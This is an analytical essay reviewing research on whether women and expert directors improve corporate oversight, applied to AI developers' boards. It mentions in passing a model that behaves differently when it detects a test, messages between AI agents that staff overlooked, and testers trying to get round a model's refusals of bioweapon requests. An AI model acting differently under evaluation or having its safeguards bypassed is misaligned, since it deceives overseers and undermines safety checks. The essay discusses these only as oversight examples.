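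A study of 660 companies on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange also linked having more women on the board to fewer violations. According to the researchers' article in ProMarket, an economics publication, the companies or their top executives were involved in 149 violations between 2005 and 2017. Each one per cent increase in women's share of the board went with at least a four per cent lower probability of a violation. If "one per cent" means one percentage point, and the reductions compound, a ten-point increase would cut the probability by about a third (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34 per cent). That is a large effect to estimate from 149 violations. Women's share was also rising throughout the period, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for other changes in those years, such as how strictly officials enforced the law.

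The main contrary evidence is *Preventing and Controlling Corporate Crime* (Simpson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020), from a project funded by the US Department of Justice. The researchers followed 3,327 listed American companies from 1996 to 2013 and counted enforcement actions for environmental offences, for bribery and false accounting, and for anti-competitive conduct. Nearly a quarter of the companies had at least one. An earlier finding that women directors reduced financial crime had prompted the project, according to a conference abstract by Simpson, Galvin and colleagues. The researchers instead found a weak link in the opposite direction, with slightly more offences of each type where boards had more women.

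A further analysis covered about 640 companies that had already offended. Having at least one woman on the board was associated with about 47 per cent more offences the following year, but the researchers found no reliable effect when they used the percentage of women instead. The overall result also varied with the years, industries and statistical methods they chose. The analysis is therefore weak evidence that women directors increase crime, though it counts against Post's consistent pattern.

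Part of the explanation may be that companies appoint women after getting into trouble. Each additional offence was associated with about 8 per cent more women on the board. The average board had only one woman, so this is less than a tenth of a director, but it could still make women seem to cause problems that began before they joined. Simpson and colleagues suspect that some of these appointments were "window dressing". Tokenism could explain why a lone woman didn't reduce offences, but it can't easily explain why offences rose.

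Environmental offences made up 72 per cent of the total in Simpson and colleagues' data, and companies have to test their own emissions and report the results to regulators, often every month or quarter. If a new director insists on accurate reports, the company's recorded offences may rise while its pollution stays the same or falls. Wowak and colleagues interpret more reports of minor defects as an improvement, but a similar rise in pollution reports would count as more offending in Simpson and colleagues' data. To distinguish better reporting from more offending, researchers would need to know how many problems each company actually had.

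Simpson and colleagues also found an exception that fits the recall study. In highly regulated industries, companies with more independent women directors had fewer accounting and bribery offences. Medical product makers are also highly regulated, and Wowak and colleagues think women directors made them follow FDA rules more closely. If women directors mainly improve compliance, they should make the most difference where the rules are detailed. AI developers have far fewer such rules than drug makers, so the effect could be smaller for them. This is a guess based on a few studies, and nobody has tested it on AI companies.

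### Fines at European banks

Arnaboldi and colleagues studied 83 listed banks in 21 European Union countries and counted the fines that American regulators imposed on them between 2008 and 2018 for misconduct such as money laundering, market manipulation and breaches of economic sanctions. They chose American regulators because a European bank's directors have little influence over them, whereas regulators at home might be lenient with a bank they know well. This is a sensible precaution, but Cohen and Li's findings on bribery cases suggest that American officials may have political reasons for pursuing foreign companies.

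Before adjustment, banks with more women on the board received more fines. The link reversed once the researchers adjusted for size and other characteristics, since large banks both appointed more women and attracted more fines. The adjusted model predicts that a bank with only women on its board would receive 0.27 times as many fines as an otherwise identical bank with only men. Actual changes were much smaller, with women's share rising by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year. A rise of that size multiplies the expected number of fines by 0.27 to the power 0.016, which is 0.98, a reduction of about 2 per cent. A rise of ten percentage points would give a reduction of about 12 per cent. The paper's introduction wrongly applies the 0.27 to the 1.6-point rise, but its results section gives the correct calculation.

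Arnaboldi and colleagues value the 2 per cent reduction at $7.48 million a year, based on an average fine of $364.6 million. That would be right for a bank fined once a year, but the banks averaged 0.18 fines a year, so the expected annual saving for an average bank is closer to $1.4 million.

All 146 fines went to 13 of the 83 banks, so there are few cases from which to estimate an effect. The researchers found a clear reduction in fines only among the smaller banks and no reliable effect among the largest quarter, although large banks received more fines. A fine can also arrive years after the misconduct, when different directors are in charge. The researchers reply that the current board still has to deal with the regulator and bear the consequences, but that doesn't show that its directors could have prevented the misconduct.

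To deal with selection, they used women's access to education relative to men's in each bank's home country as an instrumental variable. Countries where that access is more equal should have more women qualified for boards. But such countries may also have better courts or more honest public institutions, which could reduce misconduct in other ways.

Boards with three or more women had fewer fines, while one or two women made no detectable difference. In the recall study, one woman was enough to make a difference for minor recalls, but it took two for dangerous products. Both studies suggest that the number of women on a board can matter, but their thresholds differ, so they don't give AI companies a single number to adopt.

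### Almost nothing on race and ethnicity

Cleaver and Lee asked OpenAI for directors of colour as well as women, but research on safety and misconduct offers little evidence on whether race matters. Simpson and colleagues adjust for the share of minority directors in their study of repeat offences and find that it has no statistically significant effect. Their published figures imply that a ten-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with about 5 per cent more offences, with a margin of error from about 5 per cent fewer to about 16 per cent more. The range is compatible with a modest benefit, no effect or a modest harm.

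The estimate also comes from a model designed to study whether prosecution deters crime, and it treats all minorities as one group, so a company could not use it to decide whether a Black or an Asian director would improve its oversight. The evidence on nationality and age is slightly better. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that neither the share of foreign directors nor the spread of directors' ages had a significant effect on fines. They conclude that women's ethics and caution, rather than diversity in general, reduced misconduct at the banks. That conclusion goes beyond their data, because they measured fines but not directors' ethics.

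### Hundreds of studies of risk and responsibility

Meta-analyses cover many more companies, but the outcomes they combine are further from safety. *Women on Boards of Directors and Corporate Social Performance* (Byron and Post, 2016) combined 87 samples on whether companies with more women directors behave more responsibly or have a better social reputation. The link was generally positive, and it was stronger in countries that protect shareholders well and in countries where women and men are more equal. The shareholder pattern resembles Simpson and colleagues' exception for regulated industries, because in both cases women directors seem to matter more when outsiders can hold a company to account. But social performance includes things like climate policy and inclusion, and a company can do well on those and still be careless with a dangerous product.

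Maxfield and Wang (2024), in *Board gender diversity, firm risk, and the intermediate mechanisms*, combined 193 studies and examined several kinds of risk separately. They found that companies with more women directors had less volatile share prices and better disclosure, but they found no evident effect on the volatility of companies' operations or on their willingness to pursue ventures such as research and acquisitions. Maxfield and Wang attribute the benefits more to directors' monitoring of management than to their advice on strategy.

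If these results carry over to AI, women directors might make a developer more open about a security breach but no less willing to train a larger model. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies measured uncertainty in investors' gains and losses, while a dangerous model could harm people who have no stake in the company.

The lower volatility in the meta-analysis may partly reflect which companies appoint women, because combining 193 studies does not remove a bias that many of them share. *Women on board*, by Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff, found no evidence that women directors affected risk after allowing for unmeasured differences between companies and for the possibility that a company's risk affects whether it appoints women.

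### From known defects to uncertain hazards

Of the five steps of oversight, most of this evidence concerns the last two, deciding what to do and making sure that staff comply.

| Outcome | Study | Part of oversight | Result with more women on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to recall a dangerous product | Wowak and colleagues | Deciding | 35% fewer with at least one woman |
| Number of minor recalls | Wowak and colleagues | Deciding and reporting | 120% more with at least one woman |
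| Activity in board minutes | *Gender and Board Activeness* | Challenging managers | More with at least three women |
| Bribery penalties | Visible Magazine | Complying | Less likely |
| Violations in Israel | ProMarket | Complying | At least 4% less likely per 1% increase |
| US enforcement actions | Simpson and colleagues | Complying and reporting | Slightly more, but unstable |
| Fines at European banks | Arnaboldi and colleagues | Complying | About 12% fewer per ten points |

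None of these outcomes measures how well a company notices hazards. The recall study measures delay only from when the company learns of a defect. When OpenAI's staff missed the significance of the messages between AI agents in May 2026, a study using this method might not have started counting, because nobody had yet recognised a fault.

Speed is also a better measure for known defects than for uncertain ones. Suppose an AI developer receives 20 warnings about its models in a year, and four turn out to be serious. A board that halts a release after every warning will stop all four dangerous models but also delay 16 safe ones. A board that investigates first might stop three dangerous models and delay only two safe ones. The first board would look better in a study of only the real dangers, because it acted every time and without delay. Whether it was better depends on whether the fourth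 model did more harm than the 14 extra delays. The recall study can't show which kind of board women directors helped to create, because its data include only products that companies recalled.

Some decisions at AI companies resemble recalls, such as withdrawing a model after confirming that it helps people break into computers, or telling customers about a security breach. The evidence from medical products is most useful for these decisions. A developer could copy the three-day rule by requiring managers to restrict a model unless they can quickly show that a reported fault is harmless. The evidence is much less useful for decisions to train a more capable model, whose dangers nobody has yet observed, or to publish a model's weights (the numbers that allow anyone to run it), which the company can't recall once others have copied them.

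## Does board diversity itself cause better results?

The studies of recalls, fines and violations leave the cause in doubt, because companies that appoint women may already differ from those that don't. Economists have studied this problem most in research on financial performance. Profit is a poor measure of safety, and a company whose board delays a dangerous model may well earn less. But the financial research is much larger and includes studies of laws that forced companies to change their boards, so it shows how a correlation can change when researchers test what caused it.

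### An average close to zero

A 2015 meta-analysis by Corinne Post, one of the recall researchers, and Kris Byron combined 140 studies of about 90,000 companies in 35 countries, according to Lehigh University's *Gender diversity a plus for corporate boards*. Companies with more women directors had slightly higher accounting returns, meaning profit relative to a company's assets or its shareholders' investment. The correlation between women's share of the board and these returns was 0.047. If both follow a bell curve, a company with more women directors than the median would have above-median returns about 51.5 per cent of the time. For market measures such as share prices, the correlation was only 0.014.

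*Does Gender Matter?* (Pletzer, Nikolova and colleagues, 2015) combined 20 studies covering 3,097 companies, using only peer-reviewed studies that measured the percentage of women on the board. The average correlation between that percentage and financial performance was 0.01, with a margin of error from -0.04 to 0.07. Individual results included -0.43 for 88 Sri Lankan companies and 0.48 for nine Kenyan banks, so the average is a poor guide to any one country. Women held only 14 per cent of board seats on average, so these studies provide little evidence about boards where women hold half the seats.

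Katherine Klein, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, concluded from the two meta-analyses that there is no business case for or against appointing women to boards, and that companies should appoint them for the sake of equality. She relied heavily on the agreement between the two analyses, which she called "quite distinctive". But Pletzer and colleagues report that 13 of the 20 studies they analyzed were also in Post and Byron's sample, so their analysis is only partly an independent check on Post and Byron's.

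Women directors could change many board decisions even if their average effect on profit is near zero. Klein mentions research in which boards with more women made fewer acquisitions. If those boards avoided some bad purchases but also missed some good ones, the effects on profit could cancel out.

The published averages may also be too high, because researchers and journals tend to prefer clear results and disappointing ones often stay unpublished. Gomoryova (2024), in *Female Leadership and Financial Performance*, looked for this bias in 1,131 estimates from 96 studies of women as directors, executives and chief executives. Imprecise studies should overestimate the true effect as often as they underestimate it, but if disappointing results go unpublished, the remaining imprecise studies will report larger effects than the precise ones. Gomoryova used that pattern to estimate what a perfectly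 precise study would find.

The bias was mild, but correcting for it mattered. Before correction, the average correlation was 0.022 or 0.034, depending on how Gomoryova weighted the studies, after allowing for the other factors each study measured. After correction, different methods gave values between 0.009 and 0.023. Studies that looked for a critical mass of women reported a slightly lower average than the others, which does not support the idea that the benefits appear once there are enough women.

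The link between women directors and social responsibility seems stronger, but it is still small, and publication bias may affect it too. Klein gives an average correlation of 0.15 for Byron and Post's 87 samples, or about 2 per cent of the variation (Klein writes 1 per cent, but 0.15² is 0.0225). *Female Leadership and ESG Performance*, a thesis from Charles University in Prague, examined 547 estimates from 108 studies of companies' environmental, social and governance scores. It found very small effects and a publication bias towards positive results.

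### How one data set can give opposite answers

Large companies have more women on their boards and often earn higher returns, so size alone can link women directors to profit. The economist Renée Adams showed how much such factors matter in her lecture slides *Women on boards* (Adams, 2019). Using 9,188 observations of American companies, she estimated the link between women's share of the board and return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' investment) more than once, changing only the other factors in the calculation.

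| What the calculation allows for | Change in return on equity for a ten-point rise in women's share | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +2.5 points | Yes |
| Sales | +0.6 | No |
| Sales, industry and other features of the company | +0.4 | No |
| Sales and fixed differences between companies | -2.4 | Yes |
| Sales, fixed differences between companies, and the year | -0.9 | No |

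An advocate could quote the first row and an opponent the fourth, and both would be accurate. The last row is the most credible because its result comes from comparing each company with itself and removing the effects of changes that affected all companies in the same year. Other changes at a single company could still distort the result.

Adams took the data from an earlier paper with Daniel Ferreira, *Women in the boardroom and their impact on governance and performance* (2009), which is more informative about oversight than about profit. They found that women directors attended board meetings more reliably than men and were more likely to join the committees that monitor management. Men also attended more reliably on boards with more women, and at those companies the chief executive's job depended more closely on share performance.

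These differences did not make the companies more successful. Adams and Ferreira report a negative average effect on performance, which came from companies with few defences against takeover. Managers there already worry that an outside buyer will replace them, so extra monitoring may do more harm than good. Anthropic's founders don't face that threat because they hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. If the pattern applied to AI companies, closer monitoring might do less harm at Anthropic than at a company that others could easily buy. This inference is weak, because the result comes from ordinary American companies and the negative effect itself loses significance in the last row of Adams's table.

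For safety, the monitoring result matters more than the financial one. A board whose members attend meetings, ask questions and replace a failing chief executive has some of the habits that safety oversight needs. But Adams and Ferreira measured how readily boards replaced chief executives when the share price fell, and a board that does this might still keep one who ignores safety warnings while the price is rising.

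### Norway's 40 per cent quota

Norway provided the best-known natural experiment. A 2003 law required public limited companies to give women about 40 per cent of board seats, up from 9 per cent at the time. Compliance was voluntary until the government made the quota binding in December 2005. Companies then had two years to comply or face liquidation, and all had complied by April 2008.

Ahern and Dittmar (2012) concluded in *The Changing of the Boards* that the quota had been costly. They compared companies with all-male boards, which had to change the most, with companies that already had women directors. Harvard's summary of the paper gives the main figures. When a minister first announced his support for a quota, shares in companies with all-male boards fell by 3.5 per cent relative to their industries, while shares in the others barely moved. Over the following years, each ten-point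 increase in women's share of board seats lowered Tobin's Q (a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets) by 0.19, about an eighth of the average of 1.53.

Ahern and Dittmar blamed the new directors' inexperience. Only 31 per cent of the new women directors had been chief executives, compared with 69 per cent of the men who kept their seats, and the women were also younger. On this account, the companies suffered because they had to replace experienced directors quickly and few women had run companies.

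Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, reworked Ahern and Dittmar's analysis and found no reliable loss. The minister, Ansgar Gabrielsen, announced his support for a quota in a newspaper interview on Friday 22 February 2002, but his own party opposed quotas, and he publicly withdrew the statement on Saturday. Ahern and Dittmar had measured returns over five trading days around the Friday, which included both pieces of news. When Eckbo and colleagues separated the days, they found no significant fall on the Friday. The fall came on the Monday, after investors had learned that a quota was less likely. Taken at face value, this would mean that investors had wanted the quota.

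Eckbo and colleagues don't accept that conclusion either, because Ahern and Dittmar treated the returns of their 94 companies as independent evidence, although shares on one exchange tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between each pair of companies' returns is ρ, ignoring it makes the margin of error too small by a factor of √(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of companies. With 94 companies and a typical ρ of 0.1, the factor is √10.3, or 3.2. After Eckbo and colleagues corrected for this, the returns on the Friday and the Monday didn't stand out from ordinary market movements, and neither did the returns after later news about the law.

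Eckbo and colleagues also questioned the long-term loss. Ahern and Dittmar had used women's share of each board in 2002 to predict how much the quota would change that board. But larger companies had more women on their boards in 2002, and size affects Tobin's Q directly. The supposed effect of the quota appeared only when the financial crisis began. Eckbo and colleagues got similar results when they replaced women's share with company size, and the effect was no longer significant when they left out five large government-controlled companies, which had better access to money during the crisis.

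The claim about inexperience also looks weaker. Under a narrow definition, which counted only recent chief executives of public companies or the largest private ones, experienced directors made up about 17 per cent of the average board throughout 1998 to 2013. Eckbo and colleagues also cite research showing that the new female directors were better educated and had more professional experience than the women who served before the quota.

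The two sides also disagreed about how many companies had avoided the quota. Ahern and Dittmar noted that Norway had over 30 per cent fewer public limited companies in 2009 than in 2001, and inferred that many had changed their legal form to avoid it. Eckbo and colleagues searched news reports and found that every listed company that left the exchange did so because of a merger, a takeover or bankruptcy. Some unlisted companies did convert, but those with fewer women were no more likely to do so after controlling for the year.

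Eckbo and colleagues have the stronger case, particularly about the announcement, where the original conclusion depends on overlooking the minister's retraction. But they didn't show that the quota cost nothing. They still estimate a fall of 2.2 per cent over the five days, and the correction that makes this statistically insignificant also means that the test could easily miss a modest loss or gain. For an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars, even a 1 per cent loss would amount to billions.

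### Results from other quotas

Because the number of directors must be whole, a quota can require a larger share of women on one board than on another of similar size. Under Norway's rule, a board of five needed two women (40 per cent) and a board of six needed three (50 per cent). *Gender Diversity in Corporate Boards* (Kuzmina and Melentyeva, 2022) used such differences across European countries to compare companies that were pushed towards more women by rounding with those that were not. Having more women on the board raised both Tobin's Q and shareholders' returns, and greater risk-taking did not explain the gains.

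This method avoids much of the selection problem, as long as companies don't change the size of their boards in response. Some Norwegian companies may have done so. Eckbo and colleagues found that after the quota, boards of five became more common and boards of four and six less common. A company that cut its board from six to five could appoint two women instead of three. If the companies most reluctant to appoint women were the ones that changed size, rounding would no longer have assigned women almost at random.

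*Board gender diversity and firm performance* (Wu et al., 2025) reports the opposite result. It used an instrumental variable with data from 40 countries and found that women directors reduced performance, though by less in countries with stronger rule of law and less corruption. Post and Byron also found more positive results in countries that protect shareholders well. The two studies disagree about whether the average effect is good or bad, but both suggest that the effect is more favorable where institutions are stronger.

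*The effects of board gender quotas* (De Acutis, Weber and Wurm, 2024) covers 51 studies of quotas in 11 countries. Of 496 estimates, weighted so that no study counted too heavily, 34 per cent were significantly positive, 21 per cent significantly negative and 45 per cent not distinguishable from zero. If quotas had no effects and every study were sound, about 5 per cent would be significant by chance, split evenly between the two directions. The results therefore mean that quotas have different effects on different outcomes, that many of the studies have flaws like the ones in the Norwegian research, or, probably, both.

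The results depended heavily on what researchers measured. Nearly 40 per cent of estimates for company performance were significantly positive, but for the stock market's response, 43 per cent were significantly negative and only 16 per cent positive. This is possibly because share prices react to investors' expectations, which may be wrong. Investors may dislike being told whom to appoint, or may underrate women. Negative studies also attracted more citations, so they are better known than their number justifies.

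De Acutis and colleagues recorded the direction of each result but not its size, so their percentages can't show whether the gains outweigh the losses. They also had to decide what counts as an improvement, and they coded a fall in directors' average age as positive, whereas Ahern and Dittmar treated younger directors as part of the problem.

Ten of the 51 studies examine California's quota, which judges struck down in 2022. Several studies have linked the Norwegian and Californian quotas to lower company values. *Do Board Gender Quotas Affect Firm Value?*, a research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls California's law an ideal setting because it changed boards for reasons outside the companies' control. But the law affected all the companies at once, so researchers have to deal with the same correlation between share prices as in Norway. It also lasted less than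 four years, which is too short to show much about how the new boards performed. Across the American studies, which cover California and Washington state, 30 per cent of estimates were significantly positive and 24 per cent significantly negative.

Appointing more women to a board may not itself lead to more women executives. Edacherian, Karna and colleagues (2024), in *Women at Multiple Levels of Strategic Leadership*, found in a meta-analysis that boards with more women tend to oversee more women executives, and they argue that this helps to explain the link between women directors and profit. If so, directors would affect a company partly through the managers they choose, and could plausibly affect safety in the same way. But most of the quota estimates that De Acutis and colleagues collected show no clear effect on women below board level. The correlation may instead arise because companies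 that welcome women appoint them at both levels.

Studies of quotas have paid little attention to safety. The main outcomes that De Acutis and colleagues describe are directors' characteristics, company performance, share prices and women's careers, not accidents or recalls. Researchers could check whether workplace injuries or product recalls changed more at the Norwegian, French or Italian companies that had to appoint the most women. That would test the recall study's conclusion better than another comparison of companies that chose their own boards.

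### McKinsey's claims

Executives and campaigners often rely on reports from the consulting firm McKinsey, which make diversity look far more profitable than the academic research does. In 2015 McKinsey reported that 61 per cent of American companies with the most racially and ethnically diverse executives had profit margins above their industry's median, compared with 41 per cent of the least diverse. Its fourth report, *Diversity matters even more* (2023), added figures for boards. Companies in the top quarter for women directors were 27 per cent more likely to outperform financially than those in the bottom quarter, and for ethnic diversity the figure was 13 per cent. These percentages compare the likelihood of outperforming, not the amount of profit. If 44 per cent of the bottom group outperformed, for example, a 27 per cent higher likelihood would mean that 56 per cent of the top group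 did.

Green and Hand (2024), in *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*, tried to reproduce McKinsey's results for race and ethnicity. McKinsey would not give them its data or the names of the companies it had studied, so they applied its method to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They classified nearly 7,000 executives from names and photographs, as McKinsey had. Among the most diverse companies, 54.0 per cent had above-median profit margins, compared with 51.2 per cent of the least diverse, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Green and Hand then repeated their tests with five other measures of performance, such as sales growth and return on equity. Of the 40 results, 37 showed no significant relationship, one was positive and two were negative.

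Green and Hand also found that McKinsey's 2015 report compared companies' executives in 2014 with profits from 2010 to 2013. An executive hired in 2014 can't have raised those earlier profits, but a company that had done well might have had more money and a better reputation to recruit with. Green and Hand used the same timing to repeat the test, so their results can't show how executive diversity affects later profits either.

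According to RealClearInvestigations' *That Diversity Means Profits Mantra Doesn't Fare Well Under Scrutiny* (2021), a McKinsey spokesperson replied to an earlier draft that Green and Hand had defined diversity differently and used a smaller, purely American data set, and that their results were "directionally similar". McKinsey's sample was larger, with 1,036 companies in 15 countries against 497. But only 322 of McKinsey's companies were American, so Green and Hand had a larger sample of the American companies they set out to study. They found a gap of 2.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly -10 to +15. That range excludes the 20-point gap McKinsey reported in 2015, but not a smaller advantage.

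The dispute is mainly about executives and race, so it doesn't refute McKinsey's figures for boards, but those figures have their own problems. *Discernment matters even more*, a critique from March 2024, objects that the fourth report repeats the basic errors of the earlier ones and defends its method as consistent with theirs. A simple comparison of the top and bottom quarters also doesn't adjust for company size, and that adjustment removed most of the link in Adams's data.

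### Could anyone test this on AI developers?

A conventional statistical study of the leading AI developers would be almost useless. Suppose that the true correlation between women's share of the board and some measure of safety is 0.05, about the size that Post and Byron found for accounting returns. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of companies they need is approximately

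n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / r² = 7.84 / 0.0025 ≈ 3,100.

There are perhaps ten frontier developers, and in a sample that small a correlation must exceed 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.05, a study would find a significant result about 5 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if there were no effect. About a third of those significant results would have the wrong sign, and all of them would exaggerate the size of the effect at least twelvefold. Reliably detecting even the correlation of 0.15 for social responsibility would take about 350 companies.

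Adding smaller developers to the sample would help more than following the same ten companies for longer, because boards change slowly and each year's board closely resembles the last. The California study of women on AI boards covered 140 companies, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.24. But most of those companies don't build the most powerful models, and a correlation that large would be surprising.

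Two companies are too few to test whether women directors affect safety practices. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has outside experts grade developers on those practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+. In autumn 2026, women held 33 per cent of the seats on Anthropic's board and 18 per cent on the OpenAI Foundation's. The equal grades do not rule out an effect. A higher grade for Anthropic would not have established one either, because any two companies that differ in both grade and share of women directors produce a perfect correlation.

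Several of the directors joined after the experts had awarded the grades, so the comparison also repeats McKinsey's mistake with timing. The companies differ in their founders, legal structures and research as well as their boards. The index grades governance as part of safety, so a company's structure affects its score whether or not that structure has prevented any harm. Google DeepMind, which got a C, belongs to Alphabet, whose board also directs a search engine and an advertising business, and it is unclear how much that board influenced DeepMind's grade.

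More detailed evidence from inside a few companies could still be informative, especially board minutes, as the Israeli study of state-owned companies showed. A researcher with confidential access to minutes could record who raised each safety concern, whether directors asked for more evidence and whether the decision changed. Comparing the meetings a director attended with those she missed would hold the company and most of its board constant, though directors may skip meetings they expect to be dull, which would bias the comparison.

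Ten boards with 40 sets of minutes each would provide 400 meetings, but meetings of the same board resemble one another, just as the Norwegian share prices did. If the correlation between them were 0.1, the 400 meetings would provide only as much information as about 82 independent ones (400 / (1 + 39 × 0.1)). That is enough to detect a large difference in how directors behave, but not a small one. Lawyers also edit minutes with future lawsuits in mind, so a heated argument may be recorded only as "the board discussed the matter."

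Researchers could also compare how two boards handled the same kind of warning, such as evidence that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. This wouldn't give an average effect, but it can show whether a director's background mattered in that case, for instance because she recognised a danger from earlier work, or because her colleagues ignored an objection that later proved correct. Interviews and dated emails would be more useful than the outcome alone, since a board can reach a good decision by luck.

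Klein points out that nobody can randomly assign directors to companies. Researchers can, however, randomly assign them to mock boards. They could give experienced directors the papers for an imaginary model release, hide a serious flaw in some of the test results, and compare how often mixed and all-male boards find it. Some of the imaginary models should be safe, so that a board can't do well by rejecting everything. To detect a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share of boards that find the flaw, researchers would need about 170 boards of each kind, or 1,700 directors at five per board. Recruiting that many would be hard because few directors have a day to spare.

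A smaller experiment could test one step of the argument. Directors would all read the same objection to a release, signed with a man's name for half of them and a woman's for the rest, and then decide whether to ask for a delay. About 340 directors would be enough to detect a difference of the same size. The result would show whether directors discount a woman's warning, as the theory of tokenism predicts. It wouldn't show whether women are more likely than men to give the warning, or whether directors would behave the same way with billions of dollars and their own seats at stake.

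## Does expertise on the board matter more than demographic diversity?

Expertise probably matters more than demographic diversity when directors have to judge a technical danger, but adding experts doesn't always make a company safer. English hospitals with more doctors on their boards had better quality ratings, while American banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse during it.

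The case for expertise is that directors have to understand a hazard before they can oversee it. Suppose managers report that a new AI model refused 98 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. A director who knows how people attack such models would ask how hard the testers had tried to get round the refusals. One who knows biology would ask what information the model gave in the other 2 per cent of cases. A director who knows neither subject might take the figure as good news and not question it.

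### Doctors on hospital boards

Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013), in *Clinicians on the board*, looked up the qualifications of directors at the trusts that run England's public hospitals. They gathered 240 yearly observations from 2006 to 2009, covering 102 of the 169 trusts in the last year. On average, doctors held 14 per cent of board seats, and nurses and other health professionals held 12 per cent. A regulator rated each trust's quality from one (weak) to four (excellent), using standards that included safety, infection rates and waiting times.

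When doctors' share of the board rose from 8 to 18 per cent, or from one doctor to two on a typical board of about 12, the predicted chance of a top rating rose from 22.8 to 30.2 per cent. Nurses made no clear difference. The estimate for doctors is imprecise, and the published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of 17.

The result for deaths was firmer. Veronesi and colleagues compared each hospital's deaths with the number expected for its patients, using a ratio where 100 means as many deaths as expected. The same increase in doctors was associated with a ratio about six points lower. A second doctor on the board could hardly have prevented six of every 100 expected deaths alone, so other differences between the hospitals probably explain part of the link.

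The same calculations include the share of women on each board, which allows a rare direct comparison between expertise and demographic diversity. A ten-point rise in women's share changed the predicted chance of a top rating by less than one point, with a margin of error from about three points lower to five points higher. That range overlaps with the one for doctors, so the ratings alone don't establish that doctors matter more. Women's share had no clear link to deaths either, but the difference between the estimated links to deaths for women and doctors is too large to explain easily by chance. Women already held 35 per cent of the seats on average, so the data provide little evidence about what happens when an all-male board appoints its first woman.

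Good hospitals might also find it easier to recruit doctors as directors. Veronesi and colleagues tried to rule this out by using each board's membership in one year to predict the hospital's rating in the next. This rules out doctors joining because of a good new rating, but a hospital that was well run in both years could still have attracted doctors for that reason. The recall study compared each maker of medical products with itself over time, but Veronesi and colleagues didn't do this for hospitals.

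Most of the clinicians were also executives of their hospitals. English trusts must have a medical director and a nursing director on the board, and both are managers. The result is therefore better evidence about having experts among the managers on a board than about having outside experts check those managers. Anthropic's board, whose only AI researcher is the company's chief executive, resembles these hospital boards more than OpenAI's does.

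Directors' expertise seems to help most in their own field. In *Business Experts on Public Sector Boards*, Kirkpatrick, Vallascas and Veronesi found that having more business experts on a board improved an organisation's financial management but had no effect on the quality of its services. Directors without medical training may not try to oversee care. Ashish Jha, a Harvard physician, told The New York Times (2015) that many American hospital directors are community leaders who regard clinical quality as the doctors' job.

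### Why expert directors can take more risk

Banks and AI developers can both profit from a dangerous strategy for years before it causes losses. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis. These banks performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis and clearly worse during it.

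An earlier version of the research, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers between 193 and 322 institutions a year, each with over $1 billion in assets. Financial experts made up about a quarter of their independent directors. Where that proportion was one standard deviation higher, share prices fell a further 5 per cent during the crisis, compared with an average fall of 40 per cent. Across the whole sample, the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for property lending and sources of funding, but it held among the larger banks. Large banks with more experts also kept less capital, which absorbs losses.

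Minton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have understood that taking risks was good for shareholders. Suppose a bank's shareholders have $5 billion at stake, and a new business has a 90 per cent chance of earning $2 billion and a 10 per cent chance of losing $30 billion. On average it loses $1.2 billion (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30). But the shareholders can't lose more than their $5 billion, so on average they gain $1.3 billion (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5). If the business fails, creditors, deposit insurers and taxpayers bear the other $25 billion. An expert loyal to the shareholders would approve the business, whereas a director who didn't understand it might reject it out of unease.

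Similarly, an AI developer's shareholders would collect the profits from an early release but bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Anthropic gave this kind of problem as its reason for introducing the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, and listed systemic risk from banks among its examples of harm to outsiders. An expert director's knowledge is therefore more likely to improve safety if her legal duties and financial interests also give her reason to protect people outside the company.

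In their 2011 summary of the research, Minton and colleagues offer another explanation, that people who know complex financial products well become more comfortable with them. AI researchers could similarly get used to strange model behaviour because they see it every week.

The bank results may not be causal. A bank willing to take risks might recruit financiers because it already plans to expand, though Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives were choosing experts to approve their strategies. They also defined experts broadly, to include accountants, professional investors and business professors, and only 12 per cent of the experts were commercial bankers. They acknowledge that other researchers, who measured expertise by directors' average years in banking, got very different results.

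*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) presents an index of risk controls at 72 bank holding companies that owned 78 per cent of American banking assets. Four of the index's six parts concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether he or she is among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two parts are whether the board's risk committee meets more often than average and whether any of its independent members has worked in finance.

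Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on this index before the crisis had about 11 per cent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, meaning their shares lost less on their worst days. When the researchers compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010, a similar rise in the index was followed by 13 per cent lower tail risk the next year. A bank that becomes more cautious might strengthen its risk management and cut its risks at the same time, so even this comparison doesn't establish what caused the fall in tail risk.

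The two bank studies conflict less than they appear to. One expert on a committee that meets often and hears from a powerful risk officer has a specific job, while a board full of financiers may have no such arrangement. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more finance-experienced directors had weaker risk management on average, which they interpret as banks substituting one for the other. If so, the substitution worked out badly for the large banks in Minton and colleagues' sample. But the index combines all six parts, so it can't show how much the director with financial experience contributed.

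### Counting directors who know about AI

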